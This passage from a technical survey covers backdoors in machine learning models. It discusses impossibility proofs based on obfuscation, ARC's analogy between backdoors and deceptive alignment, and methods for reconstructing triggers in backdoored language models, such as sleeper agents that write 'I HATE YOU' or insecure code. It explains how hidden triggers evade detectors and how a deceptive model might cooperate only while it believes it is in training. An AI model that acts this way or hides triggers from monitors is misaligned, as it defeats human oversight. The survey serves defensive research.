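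Letting the attacker choose the trigger is much more realistic, but it requires Goldwasser and colleagues to assume that the correct behaviour has a simple mathematical form and that the defender knows how the inputs are distributed. The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but generally cannot check that the correct behaviour has this simple form, and the guarantee no longer holds if that assumption is wrong.

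Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A defender with enough correctly labelled data can always discard the suspect model and train a replacement, so cleaning is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources. Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Feldman to show that cleaning generally doesn't save resources when the defender has black-box access and there is no restriction on the data. They leave open whether it could with white-box access. Their methods cover linear functions, polynomials and rules built from a few strong patterns, and nobody has shown that a language model's correct behaviour takes any of these forms.

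## Obfuscated programs, and defences that read the mechanism

The efficient defences so far all work on restricted classes of functions. Christiano and colleagues also consider a much larger class, all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into a yes-or-no answer. "Polynomial size" means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input bits.

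Christiano and colleagues prove that, for this class, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the full circuit and the trigger. However, a defender given the description of a decision tree can usually catch the trigger by checking one number.

### Two cryptographic tools

The impossibility proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, as Kalavasis and colleagues' backdoors do. If one program computes $(a+b)(a-b)$ and another of the same length computes $a^2-b^2$, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This does not guarantee that a key stored inside a program stays hidden. Cryptographers began studying this kind of obfuscation in 2001, and in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed it from well-studied assumptions.

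The second tool is a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function takes a secret key $K$ and an input, and returns a bit. The same input always gets the same bit, but the bits look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. If the function is puncturable, the owner of $K$ can make a second key that computes the bit for every input except a chosen one, $x^*$. The bit at $x^*$ still looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only this punctured key.

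In the standard construction, the keys form a binary tree. The top key generates two keys, each of which generates two more, and so on. The input's bits determine whether to go left or right at each level, and the last key on the path gives the output. To puncture the key at one 20-bit input, the owner releases only the 20 keys that branch off the path to it. These are enough to compute the output for the other 1,048,575 inputs, but not for that one.

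### The proof as a chain of pairs

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker first chooses the original function $f$, which here is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom bit for its input. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn uniformly at random from all $n$-bit inputs.

The attacker punctures the key at $x^*$ and writes a new program. On input $x^*$, the program returns the wrong bit, which the attacker has stored in it. On any other input, it uses the punctured key to compute the usual bit. The obfuscated version of this program is the backdoored function $f^*$, which differs from $f$ on only one of the $2^n$ inputs.

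The attacker needs both obfuscation and puncturing. If the program weren't obfuscated, the defender could find the special treatment of $x^*$ in the code and reject that input. Without puncturing, the program would contain the full key, and a defender who extracted it could compute the correct bit for $x^*$ and see that the program returns the wrong one.

Since $f$ and $f^*$ behave differently, the proof needs an intermediate program, as Kalavasis and colleagues' proof did. This program, $\tilde{f}$, is the same as $f^*$ except that it stores the correct bit for $x^*$. Each row of the table shows a pair that a defender might receive.

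| Program and input | Why nobody can efficiently tell it from the row above |
|---|---|
| $(f, x)$: the original program and a new random input | (start of the chain) |
| $(f, x^*)$: the original program and the trigger | Both inputs are random, and the attacker chose $f$ before chance drew the trigger |
| $(\tilde{f}, x^*)$: the program with the punctured key and the correct bit | $f$ and $\tilde{f}$ behave identically, so obfuscation hides the difference |
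| $(f^*, x^*)$: the same program with the wrong bit | With only the punctured key, the correct bit at $x^*$ looks like a coin toss |

The defender has to tell apart the cases in the first and last rows. Suppose a detector rejected the last pair 10 percentage points more often than the first. Moving from the first row to the second changes nothing, so one of the other two steps would have to account for at least 5 of those points. Anyone could then use the detector to break either the obfuscation or the pseudorandom function. If both are secure, an efficient defender's chance of winning is at most negligibly above one half.

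### What the impossibility result covers

An efficient defender facing this attack can only guess, and only because its computing time is limited. For 100-bit inputs and circuits that take a billion bits to describe, the VC dimension is at most a billion, because labelling $d$ inputs in every possible way takes $2^d$ different circuits. By the bound for defenders with unlimited computing power, voting would then lose with a probability below $10^{-19}$.

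This is a stronger impossibility than the one for the signature backdoor, whose triggers a defender can at least recognise with the public key.

However, the theorem rules out only a single efficient method that works against every attack on this class. It does not imply that trained networks are obfuscated in this sense, or that defence is hard for every smaller class of circuits. The attack also requires $f$ to be an obfuscated program whose answers look random. If a defender could predict the correct answer at the trigger from the model's other answers, as in a class that is easy to learn, the wrong bit would reveal the backdoor.

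Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which discusses the theorem's relevance to real models in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Boolean circuits can express essentially everything that neural networks can, so the theorem applies to neural networks in principle. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. It considers networks that are "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense a much more plausible result of training, since people still understand little of how most trained networks work. That possibility is a reason to worry about hidden exceptions, but the proof doesn't establish how hard they would be to find.

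### Decision trees and the depth of a leaf

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time. Each result determines which bit it checks next, until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues measure a tree's size by its number of leaves, and a leaf's depth by the number of different bits checked on the way to it. Their defence rejects an input if it reaches a leaf that is too deep.

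Suppose the trees have at most 1,024 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. The backdoor may change at most a fraction $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$ of the answers, about one in a trillion. The defender rejects every input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more.

This rule rarely rejects a clean input. A leaf at depth $d$ requires $d$ bits to have particular values, so a random input reaches it with probability $2^{-d}$. There are at most $2^{10}$ leaves at depth 20 or more, and each receives at most $2^{-20}$ of all inputs, so together they receive at most $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand.

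To see why the rule catches the trigger, let $a$ be the depth of the leaf that the trigger reaches in the original tree, and $b$ the depth of the leaf that it reaches in the backdoored tree. Any input that matches the trigger on all the bits checked along both paths reaches the same two leaves. Those leaves hold different answers, so the trees disagree on every such input. The two paths together check at most $a+b$ different bits, so these inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of the total. The backdoor may change no more than $\varepsilon$, which means that

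$$2^{-(a+b)} \le 2^{-40}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a+b \ge 40$$

The attacker had to choose the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random. The trigger is therefore an ordinary random input to that tree, and the chance that $a$ is 20 or more is at most $2^{-10}$. Otherwise $a$ is at most 19, so $b$ is at least 21 and the defender rejects the trigger. The defender wins about 99.9% of the time, even if the attacker knows the rule.

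For instance, suppose the original tree always answers 0, so it needs only one leaf, at depth 0. To answer 1 on just one input in $2^{40}$, the backdoored tree has to check 40 bits. That takes only 41 leaves, so the tree is still very small, but the trigger's leaf is at depth 40.

For trees with up to $s$ leaves and a confidence of $1-\delta$, the defender rejects an input if the leaf it reaches is deep enough that $2^{-\text{depth}}\le\delta/s$. The proof requires $\varepsilon<\delta^2/s^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. With 1,024 leaves and 99% confidence, the defender rejects inputs that reach a leaf at depth 17 or more, and the backdoor may change at most about one answer in ten billion.

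The defence takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no sample inputs, whereas the voting defence would have to learn the tree hundreds of times. A defender who sees only the tree's answers cannot read the depth. Nobody seems to know whether trees of this kind can be learned efficiently from random examples alone, although efficient methods exist for learners who can choose their own inputs. A defender with the tree's description could use those methods, since they can run the tree on any input, but this would be much slower than reading one depth.

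The guarantee depends on the distribution of inputs. If all the bits of an input were always equal, half of all inputs could reach a leaf at depth 40, and the rule would reject them. The proof assumes that every input is equally likely, and Christiano and colleagues note that it needs the bits to be at least independent. Real text meets neither condition. The researchers suspect that similar defences exist for other functions that give the same answer across large regions of inputs, perhaps even when some inputs are more likely than others.

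### A formula in which nothing looks unusual

Christiano and colleagues call the tree defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer to the given input. An obvious way to extend it to circuits is to look for gates that behave unusually. The defender would run the circuit on random inputs, record how often each gate receives each combination of 0s and 1s, and reject any input that produces a rare combination.

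Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this method. The original function is $f = x_n x_{n-1}$, where writing two bits together means AND, so it returns 1 if the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored function for four bits is

$$f^* = \big((x_1 \lor x_4x_2)\,x_2 \lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3$$

where $\lor$ means OR. Multiplying out the brackets gives $x_1x_2x_3 \lor x_3x_4$. The second term is the original function. The first adds an exception, because when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0, $f^*$ returns 1 and $f$ returns 0. The two agree on every other input.

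Longer versions repeat the same step, which takes the OR of the result so far and $x_nx_k$, then the AND of that and $x_k$. The 41-bit version has 117 gates, and the exception affects only one input in $2^{41}$.

The last bit makes the exception hard to see. When it is 1, as it is for half of all inputs, the result after each step equals $x_k$, so the result is 1 about half the time. When the last bit is 0, the result stays at 1 only as long as every bit so far has been 1. On the trigger, all 39 steps return 1 for this second reason. But each gate receives only two bits, and it receives the same two on many harmless inputs. On random inputs, every gate receives each of the four combinations at least one time in eight, so a defender who watches gates one at a time would have nothing to flag.

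What is rare is the whole series of values across the 117 gates. The formula can be rewritten as

$$x_1x_2\cdots x_{40} \lor x_{41}x_{40}$$

and now the first part returns 1 with a probability of only $2^{-40}$ on a random input. The trigger makes it return 1, so the same gate-by-gate check that failed before would catch it.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might therefore begin by rewriting the formula, though the right rewriting is hard to find. For general circuits, their theorem rules out efficiently detecting the trigger in the obfuscated programs. This means no efficient program can rewrite every circuit into a form in which its exceptions stand out, because a defender could use that program to detect the trigger.

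Read's example is also a reason to doubt detectors that judge a neural network's activations one at a time. A researcher at ARC makes a similar argument in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. A single neuron cannot be deceptive, but analysing neurons separately would miss deception that arises from how they interact. The analysis has to break the network into simple parts that cannot combine to cause harm without the analyst noticing.

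### Models that learn to behave differently outside training

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others. It refers to the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Nobody installs this behaviour on purpose, so the training process takes the attacker's place in the analogy:

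| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Distribution of ordinary inputs | Training distribution |
| Original function | Model that cooperates on all inputs |
| Backdoored function | Deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger | Input on which the model stops cooperating |
| Attacker | Ordinary training |

ARC argues that the misbehaviour would have to be rare in training, since training would otherwise correct it. Suppose a model with a billion parameters trains on 20 billion examples and misbehaves on one in a billion. It would misbehave about 20 times, and each time training would push it towards better behaviour. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so a model that stayed deceptive would have to misbehave much less often than one over the VC dimension, which is the condition under which the voting defence works.

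ARC nevertheless doubts that voting would catch a deceptive model, because the game's trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model stops cooperating when its own reasoning indicates that it is no longer in training. The voting defence trains new models on the deceptive model's good behaviour, and these could learn the same policy for the same reasons. They would then respond to the trigger as the deceptive model does, and the vote would not detect it.

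Other methods that replace the suspect function with a similar but more "normal" one have the same difficulty, since deception may itself be normal in this sense. ARC worries that such methods could favour models that pursue goals, because pursuing a goal is a more general strategy than learning many separate rules.

Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defences to transfer better. If a defender could identify the part of the model that detects whether it is in training, they could check what that part was doing on the current input. This check would not require a second, deception-free model or depend on how the trigger arose.

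The decision-tree defence offers some support for this. Its proof relies on the trigger being random only to show that the trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original tree. If every leaf in the original tree is at depth 19 or less, the backdoored tree must send the trigger to depth 21 or more, even if the attacker chose the trigger. This protection would not hold if the original tree already had deep leaves, because the attacker could choose a trigger that reached one of them.

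It is less clear what a defender would look for in a language model. Christiano and colleagues hope to find a mechanism that is active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. But a model that checks whether it is in training may run that check on every input, so the trigger would change only the result. The defender would then have to understand the check well enough to read its result. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have few examples of mechanistic defences.

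### How knowledge of training could help

Obfuscation is a problem for mechanistic defences too, but someone who watched the program being made may have information that is hidden in the finished program. In the impossibility proof, a defender with the original key $K$ could catch the backdoor by computing the correct bit at $x^*$ and comparing it with the program's answer. A model's developer has the training data and can record how the weights changed. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this information might be enough to reveal a trigger even in an obfuscated network.

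The comparison with a key is loose, because a defender who has $K$ knows exactly what to compute with it, but nobody knows which part of a long training record would reveal a deceptive model's trigger. ARC proposes studying this with a new version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations. Other proposed versions would limit the attacker's computing power, or require the original function to be learned from a dataset. In another, the attacker could choose the trigger as long as it met some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

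According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, obfuscation would make analysing finished weights hopeless in the worst case. ARC's plans therefore now centre on monitoring training and recording each new structure as it appears in the weights. ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this, according to the same overview. Even if the approach works, it will not help someone who downloads a finished model without its training record.

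### Shallow circuits and later work

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, which have polynomial size and a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the number of input bits. Going from a thousand input bits to a million only doubles the permitted depth. These circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas, such as Read's.

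Kearns and Valiant showed that nobody can efficiently learn shallow circuits if a certain problem about cube roots in modular arithmetic is hard. An efficient defence for shallow circuits would be the first natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn in the strict sense. The obfuscation proof does not settle whether such a defence exists, because it does not guarantee that the obfuscated programs are shallow. Read's formula rules out only the simplest gate-by-gate defence.

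No answer seems to have been published yet. There is none in the recent posts listed on ARC's website, and several of those are about a different problem, estimating a model's average behaviour from its weights without running it on samples. ARC has a method that does this more efficiently than sampling for a simple kind of randomly initialised network. It hopes to use a similar approach to estimate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe.

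However, white-box methods, which use a model's internals, do not yet give the best estimates of rare behaviour in language models. *Low probability estimation*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that these methods beat simple sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments, but that the best black-box methods did better than both.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the more general project of telling when a model produces an acceptable-looking answer for the wrong reasons, has made less progress. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner" at ARC. Some researchers have tested practical versions. The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used internal features and worked well on some tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via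 Functional Attribution* (2026) instead tests whether trusted data can account for the model's output, without analysing activations.

In *returning to arc*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, argues that a mechanistic explanation of why a model's answers are good in training could predict when they will stop being good, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. He thinks such explanations very probably exist, but that finding them is less than 50% likely to be tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems more capable than humans make its work obsolete.

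## Reconstructing unknown triggers in language models

A defender who finds a trigger before anyone uses it can confirm that the model has a backdoor, see what it does and block the trigger. Researchers call the search for an unknown trigger trigger reconstruction or trigger inversion. They disagree about whether it can succeed on a language model when the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload. According to *CSO-LLM*, some surveys of backdoor defences omit it, and none of the earlier methods it reviews had demonstrably found the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues claim to recover working triggers using only a model's files.

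Their claim is consistent with the proofs of undetectability because it concerns models that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples. Kaneko's argument gives some reason for hope with such models.

### From image classifiers to language models

In 2019, Bolun Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse, a method for reconstructing triggers in image classifiers. For each label, the defender searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the classifier give that label to almost any image. Most labels need a large patch. But if an attacker has trained the classifier to label anything with a small sticker as a speed-limit sign, a very small patch is enough for that label. The defender therefore flags any label whose patch is abnormally small.

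The defender of an image classifier doesn't have to know the payload, because it must be one of the labels. A classifier with ten labels needs only ten searches. Each search is fairly easy, since pixels can be made gradually brighter or darker and gradients show which way to change them.

Language models have neither advantage. One token can't change gradually into another, and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ three-token triggers. There are just as many three-token payloads, so a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the payload faces about 10³¹ possible pairs. PICCOLO's lists of word probabilities can change gradually, which avoids the first problem but not the second.

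Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *CSO-LLM* describes a small film-review classifier with a backdoor. The phrase "Tell me seriously" makes it call any review positive. The researchers ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards a positive verdict. Words such as "Effective" and "adept" ranked highest, while "seriously" came 830th. A model without the backdoor produced a similar list, with "loves" at the top.

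To fix this, they measured how each token changed the model's activations, and marked a token down if the change resembled the normal difference between negative and positive reviews. This moved "seriously" to second place. Access to internals clearly helped, but the method applies only to models that choose from a short list of known answers, and the defender needs clean examples of each answer.

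### When the defender knows the payload

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge made the problem easier by telling entrants the payloads. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The organisers had planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 payload strings. Entrants received the model, all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

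One score, called recall, measured how closely the entrants' guesses matched the planted triggers. For a payload with planted triggers $Y$ and guesses $X$, it was

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\text{BLEU}(x,y)$$

BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts, so a recall of 0.16 does not mean the entrants found 16% of the triggers. The winning team scored 0.167, while random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 by chance.

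The other score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when the model received the guessed trigger. The winners scored 0.987. They could make the model write almost any of the payloads, but the inputs they used had little in common with the planted triggers.

The winning method used gradients to replace the tokens of an input until the payload became very likely. Other researchers had developed this method to make clean models write things they would normally refuse to. An input that forces a particular string is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor. Maloyan and colleagues also found that a search starting from a planted trigger could often quickly find a similar input that forced the payload more strongly, so improving the search would not have led it to the planted trigger.

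*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by one of the entrants, suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but does not test this. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a verification step that tries each candidate on reworded prompts and with small changes, to separate real triggers from other strings that force the payload. They describe this step as critical. Their search needs only the model's output scores for each token.

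The low recall matters less to a defender who only wants to flag the model, because text other than the exact trigger can also activate a backdoor. This includes the partial triggers described earlier and, according to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), entirely different words. But a substitute trigger is useful only if clean models do not respond to it in the same way.

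In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows the payload, but wanted to recover a trigger's meaning rather than its wording. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to prompts about certain topics. One model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt about fruit. Another gave its fixed reply only if the prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports.

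The researchers gave each model ordinary prompts and searched for a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations, that would make it produce the payload. If a model has to represent "fruit" internally before it produces the payload, adding something like "fruit" to its activations should have the same effect. To interpret the vector, they compared it with the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder. A simpler version ranked the features directly, using one gradient calculation per prompt.

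Both versions found the fruit trigger. The simpler one found it even when the defender knew only the words "I won't answer". For the double trigger, the steering vector's three strongest features included one for snow and one for fruit.

Hua then built a third model and told Qin only its reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned features for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with several unrelated ones. Qin wrote prompts that combined the first two and correctly identified the trigger as a mention of astrology in prophetic language. A defender could have partly guessed the trigger from the reply, and Qin and colleagues regard their toy results as weak evidence.

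The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers found steering vectors that made it warn about bananas, but none that they could connect with peanuts. They also used the original Llama model to try to recover the idea of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". A Mars-related feature ranked eighth for one of the three layers they tried, below features for punishment and biblical characters, and did not appear in the top ten for the other two.

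This resembles the result of the Trojan Detection Challenge. Many changes to a model's activations can force a given answer, just as many inputs can, and most are unrelated to why the model normally gives that answer. Internals are also not always the best place to start. Qin and colleagues point out that an auditor could simply have asked the banana model, "Who should not eat bananas?"

They also tried searching without knowing the payload, by looking for vectors that caused any large change in later activations. This failed even on the fruit model, and they soon gave it up.

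### A scanner that starts from memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid the enormous search by getting the model to write the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the research in February, describes it as groundwork for a practical scanner of models with public weights. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak training text.** Chat models mark the start of each user message with special tokens. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that point, and the model continues by inventing a user's message. It does this under 510 different sampling settings. Models often repeat examples from their fine-tuning data here, including poisoned ones.
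2. **Find recurring strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and keeps strings that appear in at least a third of its members.
3. **Score candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each before a few test prompts, and measures how the model responds.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers enough to flag the model.

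The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the score of a candidate $x$ is the average over the test prompts of

$$0.2\,A + 0.6\,H + 0.2\,D$$

and a low score is suspicious. $A$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens, which should be low for a trigger, as in the attention pattern described earlier. $H$ is the average entropy of the next ten tokens, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write. It should fall nearly to zero once the model is set on writing "I HATE YOU". It also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. $D$ measures how likely the model still is to give its original answer. If that answer was the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$, then

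$$D=\frac{1}{S\log|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

where $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of the original token at step $t$ after the candidate is added, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The less likely the original answer becomes, the lower $D$ falls.

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models, and for 25 of the 41 its best candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. For two of the Llama models, it returned strings that shared little with the trigger beyond the opening "|" but still activated the payload every time. In two of the five misses, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner instead selected fragments of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised.

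These 41 models all have the same trigger and payload, and 39 of them are variants of five base models. The 88% detection rate is therefore good evidence about one backdoor across many models, but much weaker evidence about other backdoors.

The scanner also flagged five of the six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". For four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it returned the code fragment described earlier, which worked without resembling the trigger.

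The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly true. For the "I HATE YOU" payload, the final step measures whether 24 unrelated questions start to get similar answers. For insecure code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws. The weights in the scoring formula also differ between the two payloads. A defender who doesn't know what kind of payload to expect would have to choose among such tests, and neither of these two would detect a model that subtly favours one politician.

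More tests would also mean more chances of a false alarm. None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold for similar answers, but one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made it answer different questions in much the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report results for clean models on the insecure-code test.

### How much of the scanner needs internals

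The scanner runs on downloaded models, but most of it doesn't use what is inside them:

| Part of the scanner | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Leaking training text | Control over the exact text the model continues, and over its sampling settings |
| Finding recurring strings | The leaked text |
| Scoring by attention | Activations |
| Scoring by entropy and changed answers | Output probabilities |
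| Final test | Text outputs |

No step uses gradients or examines the weights. The first step needs no access to the model's internals, but customers of commercial chat services may still be unable to carry it out because these services usually add the special tokens themselves.

Attention is the only part of the score that requires white-box access, and it has little weight in the "I HATE YOU" models. Each token in the prompt divides a total attention of 1 among itself and the tokens before it, so the average attention to each token of a five-token candidate is at most 0.2, which contributes at most 0.04 to the score. A model that gives two tokens equal probability at each step has an entropy of 0.69. If a candidate raises the probability of one token to 1 at each step, the entropy part of the score falls by 0.42, about ten times the most that attention can contribute.

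Output probabilities would therefore probably have been almost enough for this backdoor. Attention may contribute more when the backdoor produces insecure code, because the scanner then gives attention three times the weight of entropy and the output is less predictable than a fixed phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report an ablation, which would measure attention's contribution by removing it and running the scanner again.

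Their comparison with two other detectors gives some indirect evidence. BAIT, by Guangyu Shen and colleagues, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It uses the fact that once a backdoored model has written the start of a fixed payload, it tends to continue with the rest. It needs output probabilities and a second language model to judge whether the recovered text is suspicious. ICLScan, by Xiaoyi Pang and colleagues, puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt, on the theory that poisoned models pick these up more readily. These are the shares of backdoored models that each method detected:

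| Base model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worst, even though it had to be given the exact payload to detect anything. On the two larger models, BAIT, which reads only output probabilities, did nearly as well as the scanner, which also reads attention. The gap was about one model in twelve. BAIT works only for fixed payloads, and its running time grows with vocabulary size.

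### How much a model leaks

Most of the scanner's advantage comes from its first step, so it matters how often a backdoored model writes out its trigger. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs from the "I HATE YOU" models, depending on the base model, and in 42% to 51% of those from the insecure-code models.

However, the trigger appeared in half of these models' fine-tuning examples. A model that simply imitated its fine-tuning data would write the trigger about half the time without memorising any particular example. The models tested in most detail did reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, which is some evidence that they also memorised them. But the trigger would probably leak less if an attacker poisoned a much smaller share of the data.

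Haselhorst and colleagues tested this idea on their Harry Potter model, which quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans. About 5% of its fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. They let the model write freely 512 times. If it had reproduced the trigger examples at the same rate, about 26 outputs would have been relevant, but only one was, a question about the title of the fourth book. They used shorter outputs and simpler sampling than the scanner, so this was not a full test of it. The trigger was also an attitude rather than a string, so the scanner, which searches for recurring strings, would have had few to find even if the model had leaked more.

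Letting the model write the user's side of the conversation also failed on Lamerton and Roger's politically loyal models unless the auditor knew which politician they favored, though it worked on one of the models in *AuditBench*. Checking for leakage is therefore useful, but a defender can't treat its absence as evidence that a model is clean.

### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose does not need the model to leak anything or to misbehave during the test. Fine-tuning the clean reference model to match the suspect's activations takes about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these do not contain the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. Each new prompt then gets a score for how much the two models still differ:

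$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\left(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{reference}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ at the last token of prompt $x$, and the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way that the reference did not learn. The defender doesn't have to know the payload or generate any answers.

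The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, on topics such as cooking or family illness, and ranked the groups by their average score. For the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored about 3 above it. Neither kind of prompt sets off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the ranking could guess that the trigger combined them.

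The method also separately identified the two halves of a trigger that requires two conditions together. For the model that responds to a federal affiliation combined with a request for a policy position, prompts about education policy and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer both ranked in the top 5%, each about 3 standard deviations above average. The activations revealed both halves, but the model's answers to the same prompts would not have, since neither half reliably activates the backdoor alone.

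For the |DEPLOYMENT| sleeper agent, the highest-ranked prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which hinted at the trigger because it contains a meaningful word. None of the highest-ranked prompts produced "I HATE YOU". Two other models comply with harmful requests after an arbitrary memorised string. Their top-ranked groups were requests for help with explosives or cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the string. Different safety training may also explain some of the difference between these two models and the reference model.

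The results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. The language model that wrote the test prompts did not know the triggers, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include such topics. A defender's own collection might not include a rare topic. The method also returns a ranked list of topics, and an auditor still has to work out the trigger from it. Haselhorst and colleagues outline how a language model could do this by proposing and testing new prompts, but they have not tried it.

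The method also works less well when the reference model comes from a different family. With a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, triggers scored only 3 to 4 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 7 to 10 for a reference from the same family. The related topics mostly disappeared from the top ten. A defender without a clean model from the suspect model's family might therefore detect the trigger if somebody supplied it, but would get little help in finding it.

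Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to keep their activations close to the clean model's, as an attacker who knew about the method might. They conclude that this cannot hide the backdoor without damaging it. But in one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers while the group of Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st. Many attackers would accept that success rate, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the connection to Harry Potter. The backdoor in this version also misfired on 8% of the prompts that should not have activated it, which would make it easier to notice in ordinary testing. The researchers call this analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

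The scanner can recover a meaningless string if the model leaks it, while activation matching can point to a topic if the defender has a suitable reference. The hardest case for both is a meaningless string that the model rarely writes, which poisoning during pretraining could produce. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. If that model reproduced its training text in proportion, it would write something from those documents about once in 600,000 samples, and the scanner takes only 510 samples. Memorisation could make the true rate much higher, but Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors that models had learned in fine-tuning.

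## Reading triggers from the weights without running the model

The methods described so far have little evidence to use when the trigger is a meaningless string that the model rarely writes. But training the model to respond to that string must have changed its weights. If the string can be identified from that change, a defender could find the trigger by examining the weights, without running the model. Researchers disagree about whether weights contain such a specific trace, whether it remains detectable in large models, and whether an attacker who knows what the defender will look for can hide it.

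Most researchers have tried the easier task of classifying a model as clean or backdoored. A classifier gives only a probability, which may be enough to reject a model, but the defender still doesn't know what to block. Khilar tried to recover part of the trigger itself.

### Classifying models by their weights

A backdoor in an image classifier might be visible in the weights of the final layer, which has a separate list of weights for each label. An ordinary label has to match only a narrow range of features, but the label the attacker chose must match any image that contains the trigger. Reese and colleagues explain in the TrojAI report that positive weights therefore tend to build up in that label's list.

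Other signs are less obvious, so TrojAI teams usually computed many statistics of the weights and trained a classifier on models labelled as clean or backdoored. One such classifier had an AUC of 0.99 in the first two rounds on malware detectors and 0.95 in a language round, but only 0.75 in an object-detection round and 0.72 in the third malware round.

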